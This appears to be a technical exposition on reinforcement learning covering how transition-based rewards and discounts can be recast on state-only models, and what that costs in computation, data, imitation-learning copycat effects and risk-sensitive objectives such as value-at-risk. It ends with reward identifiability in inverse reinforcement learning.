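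The full definition allows more merging than the simpler condition, which is safe for any policy, but the extra merges are safe only for the policy used to define them. Suppose the agent in the Left/Right example always stays. Then (Left, stay, Left) and (Right, stay, Right) both have reward 0 and lead only to themselves, so they are isotopic even though their current states differ. An agent that is still choosing its policy needs to keep them separate, because moving earns 1 from the first and 0 from the second.

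Ma and Yu add that the space usually stays very large even after merging. Another drawback they mention is that the expanded MDP is no longer recurrent, which may rule out some methods. A process is recurrent if it is certain to keep returning to every state. In the original example, an agent acting at random keeps returning to Left and Right. In the expanded version, it keeps returning to the four triples but never to a start state.

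Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove two bounds on the amount of data needed to learn with average rewards. One grows with the MDP's diameter, which is the expected time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. In the expanded MDP, no policy can reach a start state from elsewhere, so the diameter is infinite and this bound is useless.

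The other bound depends on how much the states differ in long-run relative value, and it still applies when there are states that the agent leaves for good. If rewards are between 0 and 1, expanding the state space increases that difference by at most 1.

Labels can restore recurrence. In the Left/Right example, all three labelled states recur if the agent acts at random, because a run starts in a state that later transitions can also reach.

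### When no new states are needed

Some transition-based rewards fit on the original states. To find out whether a given reward does, look for two functions of the original states, c and φ, that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a] = c(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s') \mid s,a]$$

for every state and action. The left side is the averaged reward. The right side splits it into a payment for being in s and a payment for the state the agent enters. The agent can collect the second payment one step later, when it is in s', which is why φ has a factor of γ in front of it.

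If c and φ exist, the state-only reward is c(s) + φ(s). To check this, add φ(s) to both sides of the original Bellman equation:

$$V(s) + \varphi(s) = c(s) + \varphi(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s') + \varphi(s') \mid s,a\bigr].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the reward c(s) + φ(s), and its solution is V(s) + φ(s). The change is potential-based shaping with potential −φ, so it preserves the ranking of actions.

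The Left/Right example gives four equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
c(\text{Left}) + 0.9\,\varphi(\text{Left}) &= 0, & c(\text{Left}) + 0.9\,\varphi(\text{Right}) &= 1,\\
c(\text{Right}) + 0.9\,\varphi(\text{Right}) &= 0, & c(\text{Right}) + 0.9\,\varphi(\text{Left}) &= 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two equations require φ(Right) to exceed φ(Left) by 1/0.9 ≈ 1.111. The last two require φ(Left) and φ(Right) to be equal, so the equations have no solution. If staying in Right also earned 1, they would have a solution: c = 0, φ(Left) = 0 and φ(Right) = 1.111. The reward would then depend only on whether the agent ends the step in Right.

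The grid fails too, as two neighbouring squares on the same wall, away from the corners, show. Bumping into the wall on the first square carries a penalty of 1, while moving along the wall or away from it carries no penalty apart from slips. The equations for the first square require its φ to be 1/γ below its neighbour's, but the equations for the neighbour require the opposite, so no φ satisfies both.

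In the shop, the contradiction comes from the average rewards. With an empty shelf, ordering zero, one or two units each gives an average reward of 0, so φ must be the same for all stock levels. With one unit on the shelf, ordering nothing and ordering one unit would then have to give equal average rewards, but the averages are 5 and 1.

Most rewards fail because the equations outnumber the unknowns. The grid has 400 equations, one for each square and move, but only 200 unknowns. One unknown is redundant, because adding a constant k to φ and subtracting γk from c changes nothing. A reward on the grid must therefore satisfy at least 201 independent conditions to pass.

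When rewards fail the test, no state-only reward on the original states preserves the differences between action values, but one may still produce the optimal policy. For example, suppose staying in Right earned 0.9. The equations would still have no solution, but the optimal policy would be to go to Right and stay there, which a state-only reward of 1 on Right also produces. For the original Left/Right rewards, a separate argument in the first section showed that no state-only reward produces the optimal policy.

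The test becomes exact for an agent with an entropy bonus of fixed weight. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study how to infer rewards from behaviour. They prove that all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal for such an agent have the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a],$$

where λ is the weight of the bonus and v can be any function of states. Two rewards with the same optimal policy therefore differ by an expression v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a] for some v. If one of them is the averaged reward and the other is state-only, rearranging gives the equation of the test. The agent's choice probabilities depend on the size of the differences between action values, so a state-only reward has to reproduce them all.

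*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the same characterisation to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work in econometrics. It also explains that the state-only reward is unique up to an added constant if v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a] depends on the action for every non-constant v. The Left/Right example meets this condition because the two actions lead to different states.

### The parallel case of discount factors

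A discount factor that depends on the transition raises the same problem as a reward that does. In White's three-state chain, the discount of 0 applies to the finishing move from the third state back to the first. If we attach it to the first state instead, stepping left from the second state also ends the episode. If we attach it to the third, the episode ends before the agent has made its finishing move.

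In White's taxi example, the wrong discount keeps the agent from finishing its task. The taxi must pick up a passenger and deliver them, and each step has a negative reward. White sets the discount to 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger inside. The taxi then drives back and forth around the pickup point forever, because each time it comes back, the discount removes the negative rewards of the remaining journey from the total. If the discount is 0 only for the act of picking up the passenger, the taxi makes the delivery.

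One can keep state-based discounts by adding an intermediate state for each transition. White puts the worst case at n²m + n states, the same as for rewards, and notes that fewer are enough if the discount doesn't depend on the next state. The list of costs goes beyond the number of states:

- The program has to store and update values for states in which the agent decides nothing, or include special cases to skip them. If it describes states by features, someone has to choose features for the added states too.
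- The long-run distribution over states includes the added ones, so it has to be rescaled to recover the original distribution.
- In off-policy learning, one stream of experience can serve many learners with different discounts. Each discount function may need its own expanded MDP, which makes it harder to share features and computation.

White concludes that it is better to let the discount depend on the transition than to expand the state space. For rewards, the third drawback applies to reward labels but not to full triples, because learners with different rewards can share the triples.

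### What the copies cost in computation and data

Ma and Yu write an algorithm's running time as a function of the number of states and actions, then put the larger number of states into the same function. The actual increase depends on how the program stores the transitions. If a sweep of value iteration goes through every pair of states, even those with no possible transition between them, it takes time proportional to n²m for n states and m actions. On the grid, going from 100 states to 80,100 would make each such sweep take about 640,000 times as long.

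A program that visits only supported transitions adds up far fewer terms per sweep: 1,192 on the original grid, 15,416 on the supported triples with start states, and 1,616 with reward labels. Even the factor of 13 for the triples is avoidable, because a copy x of s is worth R̂(x) + γV(s). One can solve for V on the 100 original squares, then calculate the value of each copy with one multiplication and one addition.

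Learning from data works the same way. Zurek and Chen also study discounted problems, in a setting where the learner knows the rewards and can request random samples of the next state for any state and action. It draws equally many samples for each pair, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and solves the MDP it has estimated. For a policy whose value is within ε of optimal in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have a total of

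$$O\!\left(\frac{nm}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{nm}{\delta}\right)$$

samples. Zurek and Chen prove a lower bound that matches this up to a constant factor for learners that fix the number of samples per pair in advance.

If a learner treats the copies as unrelated states, expanding the grid from 100 states to 1,292 multiplies the sample bound by about 16 at δ = 0.05. The number of state-action pairs grows by a factor of 13, and the logarithm accounts for the rest. Using the 136 labelled states instead multiplies the bound by only about 1.4.

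The lower bound applies to the hardest problems of a given size, and the expanded grid isn't one of them. Most squares have 13 copies, and moving up has the same three outcomes with the same probabilities from every copy. A learner that uses this can estimate the probabilities for the 400 original pairs and reuse them for the copies. It needs no more samples than it would on the original grid, because expanding the estimated MDP and solving it gives the same policy as solving the estimated MDP directly.

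Results on reward machines support this distinction between the nominal and the real burden of added states. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that records the past events that affect the reward. Combining its state with the environment's gives an ordinary MDP, and reward labels are a simple case in which the machine stores only the last reward. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, measure a learner's regret, the total value it loses by not following the optimal policy from the start. They point out that for a standard algorithm on the combined MDP, the best possible regret bound grows with the square root of the number of machine states.

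Lin and Zhang's algorithm estimates transition probabilities only for the environment and works out the machine's transitions from its known rules. The leading term of its regret bound doesn't depend on the number of machine states. This would reduce the term by a factor of √2 with two reward labels, and by about 3.6 with 13 copies of each state. But the leading term dominates only after many steps. For a grid of 100 squares and episodes of 100 steps, Lin and Zhang's condition requires 16 trillion steps. For practical purposes, the better evidence is that the algorithm also outperformed earlier methods in experiments.

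A learner that doesn't estimate transition probabilities can reuse its experience instead. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a method that turns each real step into one experience for every state of the machine. In the expanded Left/Right example, an agent that moves out of Left once can update its estimates for start(Left), (Left, stay, Left) and (Right, move, Left), since moving has the same result from all three. On the grid, one real step usually provides 13 updates. The agent needs less data, but the computer still has to do the updates.

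An agent can save both by keeping a single table of Q(s,a) for the original states and adding the reward R̂(x) when it needs the value of a copy. But this is ordinary learning with R(s,a,s'), so a programmer who can change the learner this way may not need the conversion. The extra states are a problem mainly when the algorithm is finished software that accepts only a list of states with one reward each.

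### The longer horizon with intermediate states

Intermediate states increase the number of steps as well as the number of states. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a common measure of how far ahead a discounted agent looks. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. The intermediate-state construction uses √0.99 ≈ 0.995 instead, which raises it to about 200 steps. Each decision now takes two steps, so the agent still looks about 100 decisions ahead.

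The sample bound contains the cube of the effective horizon, so putting the new discount factor into it multiplies the result by nearly eight. However, the learner doesn't need more samples, because the only random transitions are those out of the original states, and it can estimate their probabilities from the same samples as before. The step out of pre(s,a,s') always leads to s', so its probability doesn't need to be estimated.

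Intermediate states can make value iteration take longer. Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor, so at γ = 0.99, reducing that error to a hundredth takes 459 sweeps without intermediate states and 917 with them, if the program updates all states at once. If it updates the intermediate states first and then the original ones, the two updates together are equivalent to one original sweep, so 459 rounds are enough.

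Learners that pass information back one step at a time also need twice as many steps to connect a reward with an earlier decision. A limit of 1,000 steps per episode, which many programs set by default, would allow only 500 decisions.

### When the extra information misleads a learned policy

A neural network doesn't store a separate value for each state, so the number of copies matters less. But the last-transition construction gives the network the previous state and action as extra inputs, which can make a learned policy worse.

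Most of the evidence comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations and then acts on its predictions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) added the previous action to the imitator's input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Imitators given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in unseen demonstrations more accurately but scored lower when they played.

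De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results from Wang and colleagues. Giving the imitator the car's past positions improved its predictions, but its average number of collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call one common form of this the copycat problem. Suppose an expert driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every moment of the demonstration correctly except when the driver sets off, so on the road it would never start moving.

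To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the imitator as for the expert. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward.

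In five of the six tasks, imitators that saw two observations still earned more reward than those that saw one, because a single observation didn't include the robot's speed. But they also used the extra input to copy the previous action. When Wen and colleagues trained the network to discard information about the previous action that didn't help predict the next one, the average reward of a simulated walking robot rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes simpler remedies from work on driving, such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

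More recent studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion policies, a newer kind of robot policy that produces actions by gradually removing noise, often have the opposite fault and miss real connections between past and future actions.

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, still find that imitators go wrong when given histories. They attribute this to training demonstrations that cover only a few of the histories a robot produces when it acts by itself and makes mistakes. In one task, a simulated robot must type a seven-digit password and remember how far it has got. Explicitly training the network to track the number of presses helped on new demonstrations, but the robot's success rate fell from 55.5% to 19%. Predicting 50 future actions at a time instead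 of 10 reduced the harm but did not remove it.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found long histories less harmful than earlier work had suggested. In a block-pushing task, longer histories hurt performance when the policy had half the usual number of demonstrations, but the harm shrank as they added more. In a simple lifting task, longer histories did no harm at any amount of data. The network's design also mattered, and one common design failed badly in many cases.

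These robots face a trade-off because many of their tasks require memory. With the last-transition construction, the policy needs no memory, because every copy of a state has the same optimal actions. The designer can therefore give the policy network only the current state and use the previous state and action only to calculate rewards. The policy is then a lifted policy and can't copy its last action. With intermediate states, the designer doesn't face this choice, because the agent makes all its decisions in the original states.

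The extra inputs are probably less risky for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it sees the results of its own mistakes. Mark and colleagues note that such agents routinely use memory. The risk is greater for a policy that learns from recordings of an expert and gets no chance to correct itself.

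## Objectives that depend on the spread of outcomes

Reward averaging preserves the expected return but not the distribution of returns. When the shop manager orders two units for an empty shelf, averaging replaces the possible rewards of −8, 0 and 8 with a guaranteed 0, which matters if the manager can't afford to lose 8.

In the shop example, averaging makes returns look safer than they are. Ma and Yu explain that averaging removes the part of each reward's variance that comes from the next state. This is true of single rewards, but averaging can also increase the spread of the whole return. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent earns 1 now and 0 later, or 0 now and 1 later, with no discounting. The total is always 1. Averaging the first reward makes it 0.5 in both cases, so the total becomes either 0.5 or 1.5.

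Once the delay is corrected, the last-transition construction avoids both errors. Every lifted policy has the same distribution of returns as the original policy, so any measure of that distribution is also the same. The intermediate states pre(s,a,s') avoid the errors too, but using post(s,a) requires first averaging a transition-based reward over s', which can change the distribution.

### Value-at-risk, variance and exponential utility

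Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile of the return G. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, define it at level α as

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \inf\{\lambda : \Pr(G \le \lambda) \ge \alpha\}.$$

At α = 0.05, VaR is the lowest value that the return has at least a 5% chance of being at or below. A higher VaR is better. Ma and Yu also study the reverse problem of maximizing the chance that the return reaches a fixed threshold.

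The variance is the expected squared distance of the return from its mean, and its square root is the standard deviation σ. An agent can trade risk against reward by maximising E[G] − kσ(G), where a larger k means more caution. Exponential utility is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta G}\bigr] \approx \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G),$$

where a negative β makes the agent risk-averse. The approximation is good only for β near zero.

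### The shop over two periods

In their 2016 paper, Ma and Yu model the shop over two periods without discounting or a storage fee. The shop starts with no stock, and each unit left at the end is worth 1. Capacity, demand, the order cost (4 plus 2 per unit) and the sale price (8) are as before.

The highest expected total comes from ordering two units whenever the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise. The paper prints this total as 6.5625, but its parameters give 5.625. For this policy, the two reward functions compare as follows:

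| Measure of the total | True reward | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| Range | −6 to 16 | 0 to 10 |
| Standard deviation | 5.02 | 2.96 |
| VaR at α = 0.05 | −6 | 0 |
| Exponential utility at β = −0.1 | 4.29 | 5.17 |

Now suppose the manager wants the best chance of a total of at least 9. Ma and Yu find that it is 0.3125 with the true reward and 0.1875 after averaging. We can check both by hand. The best first move is to order two units, which leads to one of three positions:

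| Sold in period 1 | Probability | Total so far | Left on shelf | Best second order | Chance of reaching 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −8 | 2 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | One unit | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 0 | One or two units | 0.75 |

In the middle row, the extra unit costs 6 and selling both units brings in 16, for a total of 10. In the last row, ordering one unit and selling it also gives 10. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.3125. Ordering one unit first gives a chance of only 0.1875, and ordering none gives a chance of 0.

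After averaging, any first order earns exactly 0. The shop can reach 9 only if it begins the second period with two units, which has probability 0.25. The averaged reward for that period is 8, so the shop also needs at least one unit left over, which has probability 0.75. The probability of reaching 9 is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

In the averaged model, the shop can therefore reach 9 only if nothing sells in the first period, and in that case the real shop can't reach 9. In the other two positions, every second order has zero chance of reaching 9 in the averaged model, so a solver may choose any of them. If it chooses to order nothing, its policy has no chance of reaching 9 under the true reward.

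At a threshold of 7.5, the gap is larger: 0.6875 with the true reward against 0.25 after averaging.

### Sobel's variance formula

For longer problems, Ma and Yu estimate the distribution from its mean and variance, using Sobel's 1982 formula. Fix a policy, and let P(x,y) be the probability of going from state x to state y under it. Let r(x) be the reward in x, and let v and ψ be the mean and variance of the return from each state. Then

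$$v_x = r(x) + \gamma\sum_y P(x,y)\,v_y, \qquad \psi_x = \theta_x + \gamma^2 \sum_y P(x,y)\,\psi_y,$$

$$\theta_x = \sum_y P(x,y)\,\bigl(r(x) + \gamma v_y\bigr)^2 - v_x^2.$$

Both v and ψ are solutions of linear equations, so no simulation is necessary.

The second equation splits the variance according to the next state. If the next state is y, the return has mean r(x) + γv_y and variance γ²ψ_y. The total variance is the variance of those means, which is θ_x, plus the average of those variances. Since r(x) is a single number, it shifts all the means equally and doesn't change their spread. A reward that depended on y would change it, and the formula has no term for this, so it requires a deterministic reward for each state.

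We can remove this restriction by writing r(x,y) instead of r(x) inside θ. The same derivation then works for a transition-based reward. If the reward is still random once y is known, we also add its remaining variance to θ. Expanding the state space is therefore unnecessary for computing the variance, but it is useful when an existing program accepts only r(x).

In the discounted shop from Ma and Yu's 2018 paper, averaging the reward understates the variance of the return. The shop pays the storage fee, γ is 0.95, and the manager fills the shelf to two units every period. From an empty shelf, the expected return is 38. With the true reward inside the brackets, θ is 14.16 in every state, and with the averaged reward it is 4.96. The next state has the same distribution from every state, so the variance ψ is θ/(1 − 0.95²), which is about 145.3 with the true reward and 50.9 with the averaged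 reward. The standard deviations are 12.1 and 7.1. This calculation needs only the three original states, while the expanded process has nine, one for each pair of old and new stock levels.

### How large the error is in practice

Ma and Yu fit a normal distribution to each pair of mean and variance and compare both distributions with a simulation, repeated 50 times with a horizon of 1,000 periods. They measure the error as the largest gap between the estimated and simulated probabilities of a return at or below any given value. The error is 0.145 after averaging the rewards and 0.012 after expanding the state space.

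These figures don't quite match the stated parameters. Normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 12.1 and 7.1 differ by at most 0.124, so the averaged estimate should be off by no more than 0.136. The discrepancy is too small to change which method is better.

Ma and Yu also compare the highest achievable probability of exceeding each threshold, and find that averaging the transition rewards changes it by up to 0.150. They calculate this by trying every deterministic policy that depends only on the current stock. The shop has six such policies, but the number grows exponentially with the number of states.

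The theorem that expansion preserves the distribution doesn't depend on these experiments, which only measure how much averaging matters in one toy problem. The error of 0.012 is small partly because the shop's returns are nearly normal. Ma and Yu acknowledge that no central limit theorem covers discounted returns. If one rare disaster accounts for most of the risk, a normal curve with the correct variance can still give a poor estimate of VaR.

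Ma and Yu's 2019 paper shows a similar limit for exponential utility. In a problem with two states, estimates from the expanded process match simulations for β between −0.1 and 0.1 but are far off when β ranges from −3 to 3. The expanded process still has the right distribution, and the error comes from using only the mean and variance.

### Why value-at-risk needs a running total

The expanded MDP has the right distribution of returns, but running value iteration on it doesn't optimise VaR, because value iteration maximises an expected sum of rewards. To maximise the chance of reaching a threshold, the agent has to know how much reward it has already earned, which it can't work out from the last transition alone.

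Suppose the undiscounted shop runs for four periods with a target of 24. In one run, the manager orders two units in each of the first three periods and sells both every time, for a total of 24. In another, the manager orders two and sells one, sells the other without ordering, then orders two and sells both, for a total of 0 + 8 + 8 = 16. After three periods, both runs have the same last transition and the same reward label, 8. In the first run, the manager should order nothing in the fourth period, because any order could lose money and miss the target. In the second, the manager can reach the target only by ordering two units and selling both, which has probability 0.25. No policy that sees only the last transition can choose the right order in both runs.

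The remedy is to put the running total in the state. Ma and Yu (2016) describe this as a 0-1 MDP and credit the version they use to Xu and Mannor. The state is a pair (s, c), where c is the total so far, and each step adds the actual reward R(s,a,s') to c. The agent's only reward comes at the end and is 1 if the total (including the value of any leftover units) has reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is now the probability of success, so ordinary dynamic programming can maximise it, working backwards from the last period. The table for the two-period shop is an example, although a reward label would also have been enough there, because after one period the last reward is the running total.

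The 0-1 MDP already has a state-only reward, so its state doesn't also need to include the last transition. But averaging R(s,a,s') before adding it to c still gives the wrong answer, which is how Ma and Yu get 0.1875 for the averaged shop.

Xia and Pan note that the number of possible running totals can grow exponentially with the horizon. Ma and Yu conclude that the method fails for long horizons, so for a 500-period shop they go back to normal approximations and enumerated policies. Near a threshold of 1,600, they find that averaging changes the best chance by about 0.2. But tracking the total is feasible for this shop, because its rewards are all even numbers from −8 to 16, so 500 periods allow at most 6,001 totals. With three stock levels, that is about 18,000 states per period, which an ordinary computer can handle. Exponential growth is a problem when rewards have no common unit, or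 when discounting gives the same reward a different weight each period.

For two risk objectives, the agent doesn't need to track the running total. The first is exponential utility, where a past total of c multiplies $e^{\beta G}$ by $e^{\beta c}$ whatever the agent does next, so it can't affect which action is best. With discounting, the agent still has to track the time, because future rewards shrink and so does the effective β. The second is the long-run VaR of the reward in a single period. Xia and Pan reduce this to an ordinary average-reward problem, with a reward that indicates whether the period's result was at or below the target. For this objective, the agent only has to record the last reward.

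### Running totals since 2025

Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extend the method to a wide range of objectives. Their algorithm stores a whole distribution of returns for each state and action, instead of just the mean. They call the running total "stock" (it has nothing to do with the shop's stock) and credit the idea to Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 work on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction α of cases. The total changes by

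$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_t}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by γ at each step keeps past earnings on the same scale as the rewards still to come. If G_t is the return from time t onwards, then

$$c_0 + G_0 = \gamma^t\,(c_t + G_t),$$

so the agent can work with c_t + G_t at any time. For a threshold τ, the designer sets c₀ = −τ and asks for the best chance of finishing above zero.

Pires and colleagues prove that dynamic programming works over a finite horizon if the objective meets two conditions. First, multiplying returns by γ must never reverse a preference. Second, if each distribution in one collection is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then mixing the distributions in the better collection must give a result at least as good as mixing their counterparts with the same probabilities. The chance of beating a threshold meets both conditions when c₀ is chosen so that the threshold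 is zero. Dynamic programming therefore solves this problem for finite horizons, although the size of the state space remains a difficulty.

For infinite discounted problems, the guarantee from Pires and colleagues also requires that a small change in returns cause at most a proportional change in the score. A score that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold violates this condition. In their counterexample, an agent succeeds if its return is above zero, and at each step it can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing. Waiting one more step never reduces its chance of success, so an algorithm that checks one step at a time may wait forever and get nothing. They leave open whether the extra condition is necessary.

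Including the running total in the state also allows many objectives to be expressed with ordinary rewards. Let f be the utility of the final total. Without discounting, the agent can receive f(c') − f(c) when its total changes from c to c', and these rewards add up to the gain in utility over the whole run. For a threshold objective, the agent receives 1 when its total rises past the threshold and −1 when it falls back. Pires and colleagues give a discounted version that works when f meets the scaling condition and, over an infinite horizon, the continuity condition too. This reward is again transition-based, so a solver that accepts only R(s) would need another expansion of the state space.

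They also tested a neural network agent in small grid worlds and the video game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores when they changed its starting total.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) removes the scaling condition for finite horizons by letting the policy depend on time. This covers exponential utility, mean-variance objectives and non-exponential discounts. For infinite horizons, the paper bounds the loss from planning with exponential utility for T periods and then switching to an ordinary risk-neutral policy. In the discounted shop with β = −0.1, the bound for T = 100 is about 0.085, compared with an expected return of about 38.

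Other recent work uses running totals similarly. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (Han, Liu and Yu, 2025) adds an auxiliary variable to cover variance and CVaR in one framework. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks the accumulated cost to derive dynamic programming equations for risk measures of the total. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) optimises CVaR by subtracting each reward from a remaining budget. Its rewards have the form R(s,a), so a transition-based reward would require subtracting R(s,a,s') instead of its average over s'.

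Another approach stores a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the running total. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this works for VaR, and *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) extends it to agents that don't know the transition probabilities. But the 2023 paper also shows that the popular version for CVaR can choose a suboptimal policy, no matter how finely the risk levels are divided, because it swaps a maximum and a minimum, which isn't always valid. The paper's counterexample needs only one decision. Methods that use the running total don't have this problem.

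Using the running total has a practical drawback that the last-transition construction avoids. A lifted policy doesn't depend on the record of the last step, so the agent can stop tracking rewards once it has learned. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent whose decisions depend on its running total needs the reward signal, or a model of it, for as long as it operates.

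### What an uncorrected delay does to risk

The last-transition construction delays each reward by one step. Without a correction, a return of G from the start becomes γG. This scaling never changes which policy has the highest expected return, but it can change which policy is best under a risk objective.

| Objective applied to γG | Equivalent objective for G |
|---|---|
| Chance of reaching τ | Chance of reaching τ/γ |
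| VaR or CVaR at a fixed α | Same ranking |
| E[G] − kσ(G) | Same ranking |
| E[G] − k Var(G) | Weight γk instead of k |
| Exponential utility with β | Coefficient γβ instead of β |

In the last two rows, the agent becomes less risk-averse. The effect is small at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.5 the agent is only half as risk-averse as intended.

With a threshold, even a small delay can reverse a decision. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the agent maximizes its probability of getting a return of at least 9. If it can choose between a certain 9.2 and a coin toss for 20 or nothing, it should take the 9.2. An uncorrected one-step delay reduces the certain return to 8.74, which is below the threshold, but the coin toss still has a 50% chance of giving 19, so the agent gambles. Dividing the rewards by γ fixes this, as does lowering the threshold to 0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

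## Results that assume state-only rewards

Some theorems assume state-only rewards. The last-transition construction extends some of them to transition-based rewards, because it turns any such reward into a state-only reward on triples (u,b,s). Sobel's variance formula, for example, needs only one number per state, so it works on triples. Other theorems use the assumption to exclude certain rewards. On triples, a state-only reward can be any function R(u,b,s), so the assumption no longer excludes any transition-based reward. These theorems extend only if their other conditions hold for the expanded states, which may not be the case.

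### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains recordings of an expert's behaviour. One can then train a new agent on that reward, perhaps in a different environment. But many rewards explain the same behaviour. For instance, potential-based shaping never changes the optimal policies, so one can't tell from the recordings whether a reward contains a shaping term.

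Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a shaped reward may fail when the transition probabilities change. For example, in the two-state world, suppose the true reward is 1 for being in Right and 0 for being in Left, with γ = 0.9, so the expert goes to Right and stays there. An algorithm that learns a state-action reward might return 0 for the expert's choices (move in Left, stay in Right) and −0.9 for the other two. This is the true reward shaped with the optimal values as the potential.

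If the controls are swapped, "move" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" takes it to the other state. The learned reward still favours "move" in Left and "stay" in Right. An agent trained on it leaves Right and then remains in Left forever, where the true reward is 0. A state-only reward of 1 on Right would lead it to Right with either set of controls.

Fu and colleagues therefore make the learned reward a function of the current state alone. In their algorithm, one network learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, using a score of the form

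$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The function g is the learned reward, and h absorbs any shaping. Meanwhile, the agent learns to take steps that are harder to distinguish from the expert's.

### The decomposability condition

The guarantee for this method also depends on the environment meeting a decomposability condition. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is also linked to s₃. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other.

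Left and Right are linked because the agent can reach both from Left. If the agent always had to move, they would not be linked. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this two-state cycle as an example that fails, along with a grid in which every action leads to a neighbouring square. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every action leads to a square of the opposite colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. Adding a "stay" action fixes both examples.

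To see what the condition does, suppose that two state-only rewards, r and r', lead an expert with an entropy bonus to the same behaviour. Then there is a function f of states such that, for every state and action,

$$r'(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s') \mid s,a] - f(s).$$

Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected value of f(s') can't depend on it either. If each action has only one outcome, f must have the same value in every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Linked states therefore have the same f, and if all states are linked, f is constant. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policies of an endless run, whatever the transition probabilities.

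The experiments support restricting the reward to states when the environment changes. In random MDPs with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new transition probabilities, while the state-action version did little better than random. In another test, the expert was a simulated four-legged robot, and the new agent had two of its legs shrunk and disabled. Training on the state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward and −58.8 for reusing a policy that imitated the expert. The restriction can lower performance when the environment doesn't change. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the state-action version 1,839.8.

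The argument about f relies on deterministic transitions, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the theorem only for that case. With random transitions, only the expected value of f(s') has to be the same for every action. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three states. The first and third lead only to themselves, and the middle one leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. The middle state links all three, but if every action has these same probabilities, the agent's choices make no difference, and any state-only reward fits its behaviour.

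Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the condition with the requirement that P − I have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states, P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and I is the identity matrix. This isn't sufficient either, because the two-state cycle passes, with rank 1, although an agent that can only go back and forth reveals nothing about its reward. For every non-constant v, v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a] must depend on the action, and both examples fail this test. This requirement follows from the theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that behaviour identifies a reward only up to a state-dependent potential.

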